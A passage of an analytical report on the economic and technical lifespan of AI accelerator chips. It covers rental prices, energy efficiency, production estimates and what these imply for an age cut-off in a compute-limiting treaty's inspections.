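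Tully describes a model by Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates in which an H100 makes a profit of $36,000 in its second year and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth. Brightman counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers running costs, depreciation and the cost of capital, though he accepts that the hardware can keep running for much longer.

### The reply that old chips move to easier work

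Nvidia argues that older chips remain useful for other work. Training the newest models requires the fastest hardware, but many other customers need chips for inference, which means running a model after training. SiliconANGLE describes a "value cascade" in which a chip is used for training in its first two years, real-time inference in the next two, and work that is not urgent in its fifth and sixth.

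Older chips suit the last stage because that work is not urgent. When a company summarises a million documents overnight, a slow chip matters less than it would to someone waiting for a chatbot's reply, and the operator can group the requests to keep the chip always busy. According to an analysis quoted in *MBI Deep Dives*, a fully paid-off A100 can do such jobs more cheaply than an expensive B200 that sits partly idle, and the A100's economic life is six to seven years. *MBI Deep Dives* had earlier criticised long depreciation schedules but changed its position in response to this argument.

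Better software can also make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, according to analysts at Alpine Macro, whose note Ma summarises. The analysts describe demand in China as "insatiable" and expect a black market to keep supplying it with American chips. This gives investors reason to expect good resale prices, but it also means that a retired chip may go to a buyer whom inspectors cannot identify.

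In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar accepts the logic of the cascade but doubts there are enough buyers for the chips that large operators will discard. Nvidia sells more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year, and most businesses rent computing from cloud companies instead of buying machines. A buyer also needs a building with enough power, cooling and networking, and the firms that have such buildings are largely the ones trying to sell.

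New chips might also arrive faster than each stage of the cascade can absorb the old ones. Kshirsagar compares the problem to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25–30% of their value a year. Where electricity is limited, an operator may throw out a chip that still makes money because a newer one would earn several times as much from the same power.

People on both sides have money at stake. Short-sellers gain if technology shares fall. CoreWeave has raised more than $21 billion by borrowing against its chips, according to ARPU, so it would suffer if lenders decided the chips were worth less. SiliconANGLE discloses that many of the companies it discusses sponsor its research group. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has taken both positions. While promoting Blackwell, he joked that once it shipped in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the generation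 that includes the H100. He later wrote that the A100 has an economic life of close to ten years.

In November 2025, CoreWeave told CNBC that its A100s were fully booked, and that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, it immediately re-let them at 95% of the original price. These claims are hard to reconcile with an economic life of two years. But the H100 figure covers a single batch chosen by the company, and the A100s could be fully booked at a low price. Rental indices cover many more transactions.

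### What customers have paid for an H100

The hourly price of renting an H100 depends on how long the customer commits. Customers who sign for a year or more pay less than those who rent on demand and can leave at any time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks one-year contract prices through a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. The firm, which researches the chip industry and also arranges some rentals, argues that contract prices are the better guide because most rentals last at least six months. Providers tend to leave on-demand prices unchanged for long periods, so when demand surges, available chips may run short before those prices rise.

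SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a second measure. Each hour, the firm combines prices from cloud companies and marketplaces with its contract survey, giving the largest clouds the most weight. The table shows both measures in dollars per H100 per hour. The contract range covers the middle half of the market.

| Period | One-year contract | Composite index |
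|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | not available |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | not available |

How far rents fell depends on the measure used. The middle of the one-year range dropped 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, from $3.05 to $1.70. Kshirsagar puts the fall at about 70%, from a peak above $8 to around $2.50. His figure better describes what happened to customers who rented in a panic at the top of the market, but an operator with long contracts would have lost much less revenue.

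Then the one-year price rose 38% in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis found that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and that some renewals ran until 2028. Half the providers it asked had no H100s or H200s available, even for an order of only 64. The composite index barely moved, which fits the firm's view that advertised prices lag behind contract prices.

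Programming agents and open-weight models contributed to the rise by increasing demand for computing. Memory for new servers also became so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned their purchases. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. New capacity also takes time to build. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, described supply-chain shortages, including in chip fabrication, memory and gas turbines.

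A chip's rental price depends on how many other chips are available as well as on what the chip can do. The H100's price fell 44% and then rose 38% in those five months, though its capability had not changed. In December 2025, Kshirsagar had asked why anyone would rent a three-year-old H100 when Blackwell offered better value. By March 2026, the reason was that customers had already booked nearly all the Blackwell capacity due to come online before late summer.

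Brightman's model has the same weakness, because the fourth-year loss it shows depends on the rent he assumes for that year. For an H100 that entered service in early 2023, the fourth year was 2026. At the March contract price, a chip rented around the clock would bring in about $20,600 a year. Annual depreciation on a $30,000 chip is $5,000 on a six-year schedule or $10,000 on a three-year one. Whether the owner makes a profit after depreciation depends on the cost of the surrounding server, the building, electricity and finance.

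Prices remained high in the autumn of 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October neoclouds were renting H100s for $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's price for reserved blocks of H100 time had risen 15% between August and October, to $5.97, and that Runpod's list price had risen 21%, to $3.99.

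The market may have turned since then. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a surplus of Nvidia servers that had built up within weeks. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its rents for Blackwell chips by almost 30% and that Anthropic was returning chips. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that rents had risen over the year as a whole while token prices had fallen sharply. Companies that run models for customers were therefore paying more for hardware and earning less per token, which they can't do indefinitely.

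If the surplus lasts, Kshirsagar's prediction for the H100 could still come true later than he expected. But the chip's first three or four years on the market have gone better than he, Burry and Brightman forecast. The A100 has also done well. Longport reports that new contracts signed in 2026 run to 2029, nine years after the A100's launch, although the chips under contract may have been made after the launch.

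Customers were still renting the A100 on 17 December 2025, at $1.35 an hour compared with $2.10 for the H100. They were paying 64% of the H100's price for about a third of its peak speed. Princeton CITP takes this as a sign that both prices had fallen close to the chips' running costs, below which no owner would rent them out. Some customers may also have cared more about memory than speed, or had software that already worked on A100s.

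### Resale prices and retirement dates

Resale prices should reflect what buyers think a chip's remaining years are worth, but few have been published. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a Chinese report that an H200 system bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 was worth 3 million yuan after more than a year of use. Depreciating the system over six years would have reduced its book value to about 2.04 million yuan after the first year.

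The 22% gain came mainly from the rising cost of memory and other parts, which made a new system more expensive. The figure also comes from a single machine in a country where export controls restrict supply, so it is weak evidence about resale values elsewhere. But it shows that a chip's age can be a poor guide to its price when new ones are hard to get.

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, retired its rental machines with Nvidia's K80, P100 and P40 chips in August and September 2023. Nvidia had launched these chips between 2014 and 2016, so the analysis quoted by MBI Deep Dives puts their service life at seven to nine years. Azure scheduled one series of V100 machines for retirement in September 2025, about eight years after Nvidia introduced that chip.

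These figures run from the launch of each chip model, not from the day Microsoft installed each chip. If Microsoft bought some of its K80s two years after launch, those chips served for at most seven years. The dates are therefore good evidence that customers kept renting a type of chip for more than six years, but they set no minimum for how long an individual chip worked.

A retirement date is the day Azure stopped renting out that kind of machine, which doesn't mean that the chips stopped working. Microsoft could then have used the hardware internally, scrapped it or sold it on the second-hand market, where Cao and colleagues found their V100s.

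All of these chips also date from before the AI boom, when Nvidia released new generations more slowly. Owners might retire an H100 sooner than they retired a V100 if its successors improve faster. Amazon says it has never retired an A100 server, which suggests that earlier retirement had not reached the generation before the H100 by early 2026. However, the shortage gave every operator a reason to keep old machines running.

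### When a chip loses money but is still worth running

A chip can lose money in the accounts long before its owner has a reason to switch it off. If an old chip brings in $9,000 a year in rent, costs $6,000 a year to run and still has $5,000 of annual depreciation, the accounts show a loss of $2,000. But the company has already paid for the chip, so switching it off would save $6,000 in running costs and lose $9,000 in rent, and the reported loss would grow to $5,000. It makes sense to keep the chip running until the rent falls below $6,000.

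Investors can use Brightman's test, which includes depreciation and the cost of capital, to judge whether buying a chip was a good idea, but inspectors cannot use it to predict when the chip will be shut down. Burry's $176 billion is likewise a claim about when companies should report money they have spent, and correcting the accounts would not shut down any machines.

Companies sometimes replace chips that still earn more than they cost to run. In the example, the old chip leaves the company $3,000 a year better off. If the data centre has no spare power, and a new chip in the same place would earn $8,000 a year after paying for itself, the company gains by swapping them. It then sells the old chip, perhaps to an operator with cheaper electricity or more space. The cost premise holds only if these chips stop running everywhere, but replacing them in one data centre often just moves them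 to another.

A government with a secret programme would judge old chips differently because it does not need to rent them out. If 10,000 H100s each lost $4,400 a year, as in the fourth year of Brightman's model, the government would lose $44 million a year, far less than the billions that Scher and Thiergart expect such a state to spend on evasion. It would care about the chips' absolute relevance and whether it could get better ones unnoticed. It may value a chip that no company would keep, simply because nobody is looking for it.

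Computing at the scale of a treaty limit also costs little at market prices. A run at the 10^24 FLOP cap in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues takes about 280,000 H100-hours at peak speed, which can be divided among as many chips as the developer can connect. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per hour, the run would cost about $760,000, or $1.5 million at half the peak speed. A violator would probably use its own chips, since a rental company might report the job. But at these prices, a chip's poor commercial returns would hardly discourage a state that wanted to exceed the cap.

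If the resale market is as thin as Kshirsagar believes, hidden stocks could be easier to build, because operators would sell working chips cheaply. He observes that buyers need power, cooling and expertise. This is somewhat reassuring about small buyers, who could own the chips without being able to use many of them together, but much less so about governments, which can build the necessary sites.

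An agreement could raise the value of old chips. In early 2026, expensive memory held back new servers and the rent for an H100 rose by more than a third. A cap on chip production would restrict supply for longer, giving companies reason to run their existing chips for longer than their current depreciation schedules. A ban on large training runs would have the opposite effect by removing some of the demand. Current depreciation schedules are designed for an open market with a faster chip every year, so they are a poor basis for choosing the age at which inspectors stop counting chips.

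## Energy use and performance of old chips compared with new ones

The cost premise depends on an old chip eventually using too much electricity for the work it does. Newer chips need less energy per calculation, but how much less depends heavily on the number format and on whether the chips are training a model or running one.

### Five generations of Nvidia chips

A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a chip's speed in FLOP/s by its power in watts gives its operations per joule. The table compares five generations of chips on this measure, ending with Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. By December 2026 Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, each with 72 GPUs, according to a Korean news report by Park (2026), *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*.

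A chip calculates faster but less precisely when it uses fewer bits to store each number. The speeds below are for "dense" arithmetic, in which the chip processes every number. Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high, which apply only when the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero.

The specifications come from Nvidia's data sheets for the V100 (Nvidia, 2019), A100 (Nvidia, 2021) and B200 (Nvidia, 2026), and from its product pages for the H100 and Rubin. The link speed is the total in both directions between chips in the same server or rack.

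| Chip | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s, trillions per second) | 8-bit floating-point speed (TFLOP/s) | Rated power (W) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | 16-bit operations per joule (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | not supported | 300 | 16 or 32 | 0.9 | 300 | 0.42 |
| A100 | 312 | not supported | 400 | 80 | 2.0 | 600 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 700 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 1.4 |
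| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 180 | 7.7 | 1,800 | 2.25 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 2,300 (reported) | 288 | 19.2 | 3,000 | 1.7 |

Rubin's power rating is the least certain number here. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* attributes the 2,300-watt figure to analysts at KeyBanc and reports that Nvidia originally announced 1,800 watts. If the higher figure is right, Rubin performs fewer 16-bit operations per joule than the B200 but more 8-bit operations, at 7.6 trillion per joule compared with 4.5 trillion for the B200 and 2.8 trillion for the H100.

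Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips had doubled about every two years. At 40% a year, a five-year-old chip needs 5.4 times as much energy as a new one for the same work. The B200 is also 5.4 times as efficient as the V100, but Nvidia introduced it about seven years later, so the improvement works out at 27% a year. Epoch AI's value for the H100 is the same 1.4 trillion as in the table, so its trend also appears to rest on peak speed and rated power rather than on measurements from working clusters.

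### What a working cluster uses

Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, tested whole systems, using Nvidia's benchmarking scripts on its own H100 cluster. In one test, 128 H100s trained a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion weights) and, with late-2024 software, reached 54% of their peak 16-bit speed. Patel and Nishball then estimated that the whole data centre, including processors, storage, networking and cooling, would use 3.63 joules per token of training text.

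Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or about 1.05 trillion operations per token in this case. The data centre therefore got about 0.29 trillion useful operations from each joule, a fifth of the H100's figure in the table. It drew about 1,850 watts for each 700-watt chip. Newer systems also draw much more power than their chips' ratings. Nvidia gives a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts for a server with eight B200s, or nearly 1,800 watts per 1,000-watt chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* uses a similar figure of 1,710 watts.

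Software affects performance almost as much as a new generation of chips does. At the start of 2024, the same GPT-3 test reached only 34% of peak speed. Better software alone raised the H100's output by 57% within a year. New systems can also take a while to reach their specified performance. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, because its software and reliability still needed work.

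The gap between old and new chips is wider for running a finished model than for training one. Nvidia's Blackwell data sheet projects that a B200 will train a large model three times as fast as an H100, but generate text for waiting users 15 times as fast. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* puts its later Blackwell racks at up to 10 or 20 times the performance per watt of the H100's generation, depending on the model. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) found in early tests that Rubin racks running the DeepSeek R1 model did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as GB200 racks. Nvidia advertises up to 10 times as much for a different model.

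A company selling quick replies therefore has much more reason to replace old chips than the table suggests, while someone using the chips for training has less reason.

### A training run of 10^26 FLOP

Suppose an owner has 100,000 A100s and wants to perform 10^26 FLOP of training. The chips reach 40% of their peak speed, close to the 41% that Meta achieved in its Llama 3 run. Their combined useful speed is:

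100,000 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 1.25 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The run takes 10^26 / (1.25 × 10^19) ≈ 8 million seconds, or 93 days. At 400 watts each, the chips draw 40 megawatts and use 89 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over the run. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $9 million.

The next table repeats the calculation for 100,000 of each chip. It covers the chips alone, before cooling and other equipment.

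| Chip and number format | Time | Power | Energy | Electricity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16-bit | 231 days | 30 MW | 167 GWh | $16.7 million |
| A100, 16-bit | 93 days | 40 MW | 89 GWh | $8.9 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 29 days | 70 MW | 49 GWh | $4.9 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 13 days | 100 MW | 31 GWh | $3.1 million |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 7 days | 230 MW | 40 GWh | $4.0 million |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1.7 days | 230 MW | 9 GWh | $0.9 million |

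The last row is optimistic, because chips usually reach a smaller share of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. In Patel and Nishball's test of the largest Llama 3 model, the share fell from 54% to 43%.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP is large for 2026 but probably well short of the largest. It is about 2.7 times the compute used in the main training phase of the biggest Llama 3 model, which Meta released in 2024. Developers rarely publish their totals, so the comparison with 2026 relies on hardware capacity. Nvidia's specification for a 100-megawatt data centre includes 40,000 Rubin GPUs. At 40% of peak speed, that site could perform 10^26 FLOP in 18 days with 16-bit numbers, or in about four days with 8-bit numbers. In three months, it could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers.

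Nvidia also illustrates Rubin's training speed with a ten-trillion-weight model trained on 100 trillion tokens in a month. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the weights process each token. Even if only 5% did, the training run would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

A thousand A100s could reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in the same 93 days, and the chips alone would use about $89,000 of electricity.

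### Why the electricity bill would not stop a state

If A100s have the same overhead as the H100s in Patel and Nishball's test, the 10^26 FLOP run would use about 235 GWh at the meter, and that electricity would cost nearly $24 million. The true overhead for A100s could be quite different, but only an enormous overhead would matter to a state with the budget of billions that Scher and Thiergart assume. Replacing the A100s with B200s would save about $6 million of the electricity used by the chips themselves, while 100,000 new H100s would cost $3 billion at Kshirsagar's price of $30,000 each.

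A company short of power may still replace the A100s, because B200s could do 2.9 times as much 16-bit work on the same 100 megawatts. A government that can't buy B200s without drawing attention loses nothing by keeping its old chips.

The amount of power available is a harder limit than its price. Suppose a site can supply 10 megawatts to its chips and has as many chips as that power can run. At 40% of peak speed, A100s would take 371 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, H100s would take 205 days and B200s 129 days. Buying more A100s would not help unless the owner also got more power, and large grid connections and generators take time to build.

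Owners who have more chips than they can run at full power can recover some of this loss by running them at lower power. Nvidia's V100 data sheet describes an efficiency mode that gives up to 80% of the chip's performance at half the power. This raises the V100's efficiency from 0.42 to as much as 0.67 trillion operations per joule, not far below that of an A100 at full power. The H100 and B200 also have adjustable power limits.

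### Memory

A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory for every weight, since it stores the weight, the latest correction to it and running averages of past corrections. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, so training it this way needs about 6.5 terabytes before counting intermediate results. That would fill the memory of 81 A100s, 203 of the larger-memory V100s, or 23 Rubins.

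A cluster of several thousand old chips has plenty of memory for training, so the small memory of each chip seldom rules it out. But having less memory per chip forces the developer to split the model into more pieces, and the chips then spend more of their time exchanging results.

A finished model needs much less memory than one in training. At 16 bits per weight, the same Llama model takes up 810 gigabytes, more than a server with eight A100s can hold. At 8 bits it fits comfortably. At 4 bits it would fit on three A100s or a single Rubin, although it may lose some accuracy.

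The speed of the memory often matters more than its size. To generate a token for one user, a chip must read every weight the model uses. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An A100 can read 2.0 terabytes per second, so it can generate at most 29 tokens per second for that user. The limit is 48 for an H100, 110 for a B200 and 274 for a Rubin. All four are usable, but a program that must generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before acting would take more than nine times as long on the A100 as on the Rubin.

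Grouping requests raises total output because the chip reads the model's weights once for the whole group, but each user still has to wait. Old chips therefore suit the non-urgent jobs in the last stage of the value cascade that SiliconANGLE describes.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that memory speed was doubling about every four years. But Rubin's memory is more than nine times as fast as the A100's after roughly six years, which corresponds to a doubling in less than two years. The gap between old and new chips in running models is therefore growing faster than the earlier trend implied.

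### Links between chips

Slow links between chips leave the processors waiting at every training step. An A100's links carry a third as much data per second as a B200's, but they are faster relative to the chip's computing speed. At peak 16-bit speed, an A100 performs about 520 operations in the time its links take to carry one byte, while a B200 performs 1,250.

The A100 is at a disadvantage because the same job needs more chips. Its fast links connect only the chips in one server, typically eight, compared with 72 in a Blackwell or Rubin rack. Traffic between servers uses a slower network. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), mixture-of-experts models are among the main beneficiaries of faster links within a rack, because the chips running them constantly send data to one another. On old servers, more of that data must cross the slower network.

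The measured losses from communication are fairly modest. In Patel and Nishball's test of the largest Llama 3 model, H100s stayed at about 54% of peak speed as the cluster grew from 576 chips to 2,304. Meta's much larger cluster reached 41%, falling to 38% when it trained on very long documents that required extra communication. A drop from 54% to 38% lengthens a run by about 40%. But these were H100 clusters with fast networks. V100s or A100s on ordinary network equipment could do far worse, and retired chips may not come with the switches and cables that once connected them.

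Running a model needs less communication than training one, and often none between servers. An owner can put a separate copy on each server and divide the requests among them. Slow networks therefore hardly limit total output if the model fits in one server, but they make very large models slow to respond.

### Missing number formats

The V100, the oldest chip in the table, lacks BF16, a 16-bit format that Nvidia introduced with the A100 and that covers a wider range of values. Its only 16-bit format is the older FP16, in which very small corrections can round to zero during training. Developers can compensate by multiplying the values before each calculation and dividing them afterwards, but training is still more likely to become unstable.

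The A100 lacks FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format introduced with the H100. According to the H100's specifications, FP8 doubles its speed. In Patel and Nishball's GPT-3 test, FP8 raised the H100's speed by about 46% and cut energy use from 3.63 to 2.46 joules per token. Lacking FP8 is therefore a real disadvantage for the A100, but a smaller one than the specifications suggest.

The cost of using old chips may grow, because much of the improvement in recent chips comes from low-precision formats. Epoch AI finds that raw speed has risen only about 20% a year, with further gains from specialised circuits and smaller formats. Rubin is 13 times as fast as an A100 when both use 16-bit numbers, but 56 times as fast if Rubin uses 8-bit numbers instead. If developers learn to train their best models entirely in 8-bit or 4-bit formats, owners of A100s will still have to do the same work in 16-bit.

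When running models, the A100 can use 8-bit whole-number arithmetic as a partial substitute for newer chips' low-precision floating-point formats. This runs at twice the chip's 16-bit speed and suits many finished models. The A100 has no fast equivalent of Blackwell's 4-bit floating-point format, which SemiAnalysis says nearly doubles output compared with FP8 while keeping almost the same accuracy. It can still store a model's weights in 4 bits and expand them for each calculation, which saves memory and the time spent reading them but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

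These limits increase the number of chips, the time or the electricity a job needs, but an A100 or even a V100 remains usable. An owner with a large enough stock can often accept the increase. The limits matter most to an owner with few chips, a weak network and a deadline.

### Power draw as a sign of activity

A less efficient cluster is easier for inspectors to notice because it draws more power for the same work. To perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak speed, A100s would draw about 41 megawatts, H100s 23 and B200s 14. Rubins would draw about 18 megawatts with 16-bit numbers, but only four with 8-bit. These figures again exclude the rest of the data centre. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so an older cluster also needs more cooling, and it usually needs more floor space.

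Electricity records can also help inspectors set an upper limit on the undeclared work a known site could have done. If its chips used 10 GWh in a year and were all A100s, they could have performed at most 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, even at peak speed. If they were Rubins working in 8-bit, the limit would be about ten times as high. The same electricity reading therefore gives a tighter limit for a site full of old chips, provided inspectors know which chips are there.

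Power draw is a much weaker signal for smaller runs. A cluster of A100s performing 10^24 FLOP in 90 days would draw about 410 kilowatts at the chips. With the overhead from Patel and Nishball's H100 test, the site would use about 1.1 megawatts, as much as 900 average American homes. Many ordinary businesses use that much. Power draw also doesn't show what the chips are calculating, and a switched-off stockpile uses no power.

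## Estimates of chip production and of the age of the world's stock

How fast an untraced stock shrinks as a share of world computing power depends on how many chips exist and how quickly factories add more. Chip companies publish their revenue but seldom say how many chips they sold, so researchers estimate the number from that revenue.

### How Epoch AI turns revenue into chips

For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the revenue that Nvidia reports for data-centre computing. It splits this among chip models using executives' remarks to investors, then divides each model's share by its estimated price. In the fiscal year ending January 2025, the revenue was $102.3 billion. If customers had spent it all on H100s at about $28,000 each, Epoch AI's central price for 2024, they would have bought 3.6 million.

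Epoch AI uses different methods for other designers. Google publishes no TPU numbers, but it buys the chips through Broadcom, which reports its AI revenue. Epoch AI estimates Google's share of that revenue and divides it by a price per chip based on manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon has disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it has. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates.

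By this method, companies sold over 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which brought the total since 2022 to about 20 million. The total leaves out several designers, including Meta and Microsoft, whose chips Epoch AI thinks provide less than 10% of world computing power. It includes chips that have since failed or been retired.

### Growth in sales and in capacity to run agents

The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in its quarter ending in July 2026. Meanwhile, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter to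 about 2 million H100-equivalents.

In January 2026, Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gave a higher estimate, with total capacity growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average includes the surge of 2023, so it probably overstates the current rate.

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. An agent must repeatedly consult a long record of its work, so memory and the links between chips matter as well as arithmetic. Li's measure includes all three, whereas FLOP/s counts only arithmetic.

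If few chips left service in the year to mid-2026, chips more than a year old supplied about 38% of the world's 8-bit computing power at the end of that year (1 / 2.6) but only 22% of its capacity to run agents (1 / 4.6). An old stock therefore loses relative relevance faster for an owner who wants to run many agents than for one who wants to train a model.

### The age of a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year

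Suppose that sales, measured in computing power, have always grown by the same factor g each year, and that no chip has ever left service. The total sold to date then also grows by g each year. The total a years ago was therefore smaller than today's by a factor of g^a, and every chip in it is now more than a years old. This gives:

share of the stock more than a years old = 1 / g^a

With g = 2.5, the share more than two years old is 1 / 2.5², or 16%. The table shows how this share depends on the growth rate.

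| Annual growth in sales | Over 1 year old | Over 2 years | Over 3 years | Over 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% | 20% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6.3% |
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 9.2% | 2.8% | 0.8% |

These are shares of computing power, with age counted from the date of sale. Old chips are slower, so they make up a larger share of the number of chips than of computing power.

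Both assumptions are wrong, and both make the share of old chips too high. Some old chips have failed or gone out of use. Sales also grew much faster in 2023, so fewer chips date from before then than the formula implies. If sales grew sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold in every other year, chips more than three years old make up about 4% of the stock at the end of 2026, and chips more than four years old make up about 1%.

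Epoch AI's breakdown by chip generation allows a rough check of the formula. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems contained 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs, which Sevilla estimates made up roughly 40% of world computing power. Blackwell began shipping in late 2024, so nearly all of these were about a year old or less. Adding the TPUs, Trainium2s and older Nvidia models sold in 2025 brings the year's sales to a little over half the stock. The formula predicts 60%, so it slightly understates the share that was more than a year old.

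At three years, by contrast, the formula's estimate is probably too high. Nvidia earned $11.3 billion from data-centre computing in the fiscal year ending January 2023, when the A100 was its main product. At Epoch AI's price range of $10,000 to $15,000, that would have paid for 750,000 to 1.1 million A100s. Each has about 0.32 of an H100's computing power, so they made up 1–2% of the stock at the end of 2025. A100s sold before 2022 and Google's older TPUs would raise this figure, but probably not to the 6.4% that the formula gives.

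### How far this supports a cut-off rule

Dilution is the best-supported premise in the argument from ageing. An untraced stock with a 3% annual failure rate takes 23 years to lose half its chips, but at current growth its share of world computing power halves in nine months, regardless of how the owner cools the chips or how much the owner will pay for electricity. The result also holds despite large errors in the totals. If Epoch AI's figures were 30% too low for every year, the age shares would be the same.

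If inspectors exempted chips more than four years old at the end of 2026, they would leave out at most about 2.6% of the world's computing power. This is a strong argument for an age cut-off in an agreement that aims only to keep the compliant parties ahead.

The argument is much weaker if absolute relevance matters. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it will reach about 50 million at the end of 2026. In the next table, the lower figure in each range allows for the 2023 surge.

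| Age at the end of 2026 | Share of computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 year | 38–40% | 19–20 million |
| Over 2 years | 14–16% | 7–8 million |
| Over 3 years | 4–6.4% | 2–3.2 million |
| Over 4 years | 1–2.6% | 0.5–1.3 million |

Epoch AI estimates that the world's largest AI data centre had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. Even the low end of the range for chips more than four years old exceeds both figures. These chips have many owners, most of whom inspectors could probably identify. But one owner with 10,000 H100-equivalents, at most 2% of these chips, could reach the draft treaty's training cap within days.

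China's oldest modern AI chips illustrate the same problem. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers legally acquired about 198,000 A100s before American export controls began in October 2022, though this is among its least certain numbers. They have the computing power of about 62,000 H100s, or 0.1% of a stock of 50 million. If one organisation could connect them all, they would still perform 10^26 FLOP in 47 days at 40% of peak speed. A rule that exempted chips made before January 2023 would exempt all of them.

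Under a rolling window, the exempt stock also grows. With a four-year window, between 0.5 and 1.3 million H100-equivalents would be exempt at the end of 2026. At the end of 2028, the exemption would cover the nearly 10 million sold by the end of 2024. A year later, it would cover the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, including 3.4 million Blackwells, minus any that had failed. These later figures don't depend on a production forecast, because the chips already exist. The exempt share could stay near 2.6% throughout if sales kept growing at the same rate.

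### How wrong the counts can be

Company disclosures have shown that these estimates can be far off. Epoch AI's revenue model put Blackwell sales by October 2025 at 2.54 million chips, but Nvidia's chief executive announced a number equivalent to 3 million. The difference of 460,000 chips is equivalent to about a million H100s. Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million, a difference of about 730,000 H100-equivalents. In most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

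Estimates for Huawei, which discloses less, vary even more. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025, of which 653,000 are the more advanced 910C. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs, less than half that number. The brokerage Bernstein estimated 350,000 each of the 910C and the older 910B. The US Commerce Department gave a total of 200,000 Ascends, though it may have counted only those made entirely with Chinese parts.

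Epoch AI trusts SemiAnalysis most because its work is the most detailed, and estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, because Huawei's output was only about 300,000 if Bloomberg's count of 910Cs is right. The difference of 230,000 is around 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 but more than a tenth of China's, which is the share that would matter to an inspector checking a Chinese declaration.

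Huawei's supply also complicates a rule based on production date. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the main pieces of silicon in each chip, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls. Huawei could store dies and assemble them into chips later, so the rule would have to specify whether the production date is when the die was made or when the chip was finished.

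### Smuggled chips and how old they are

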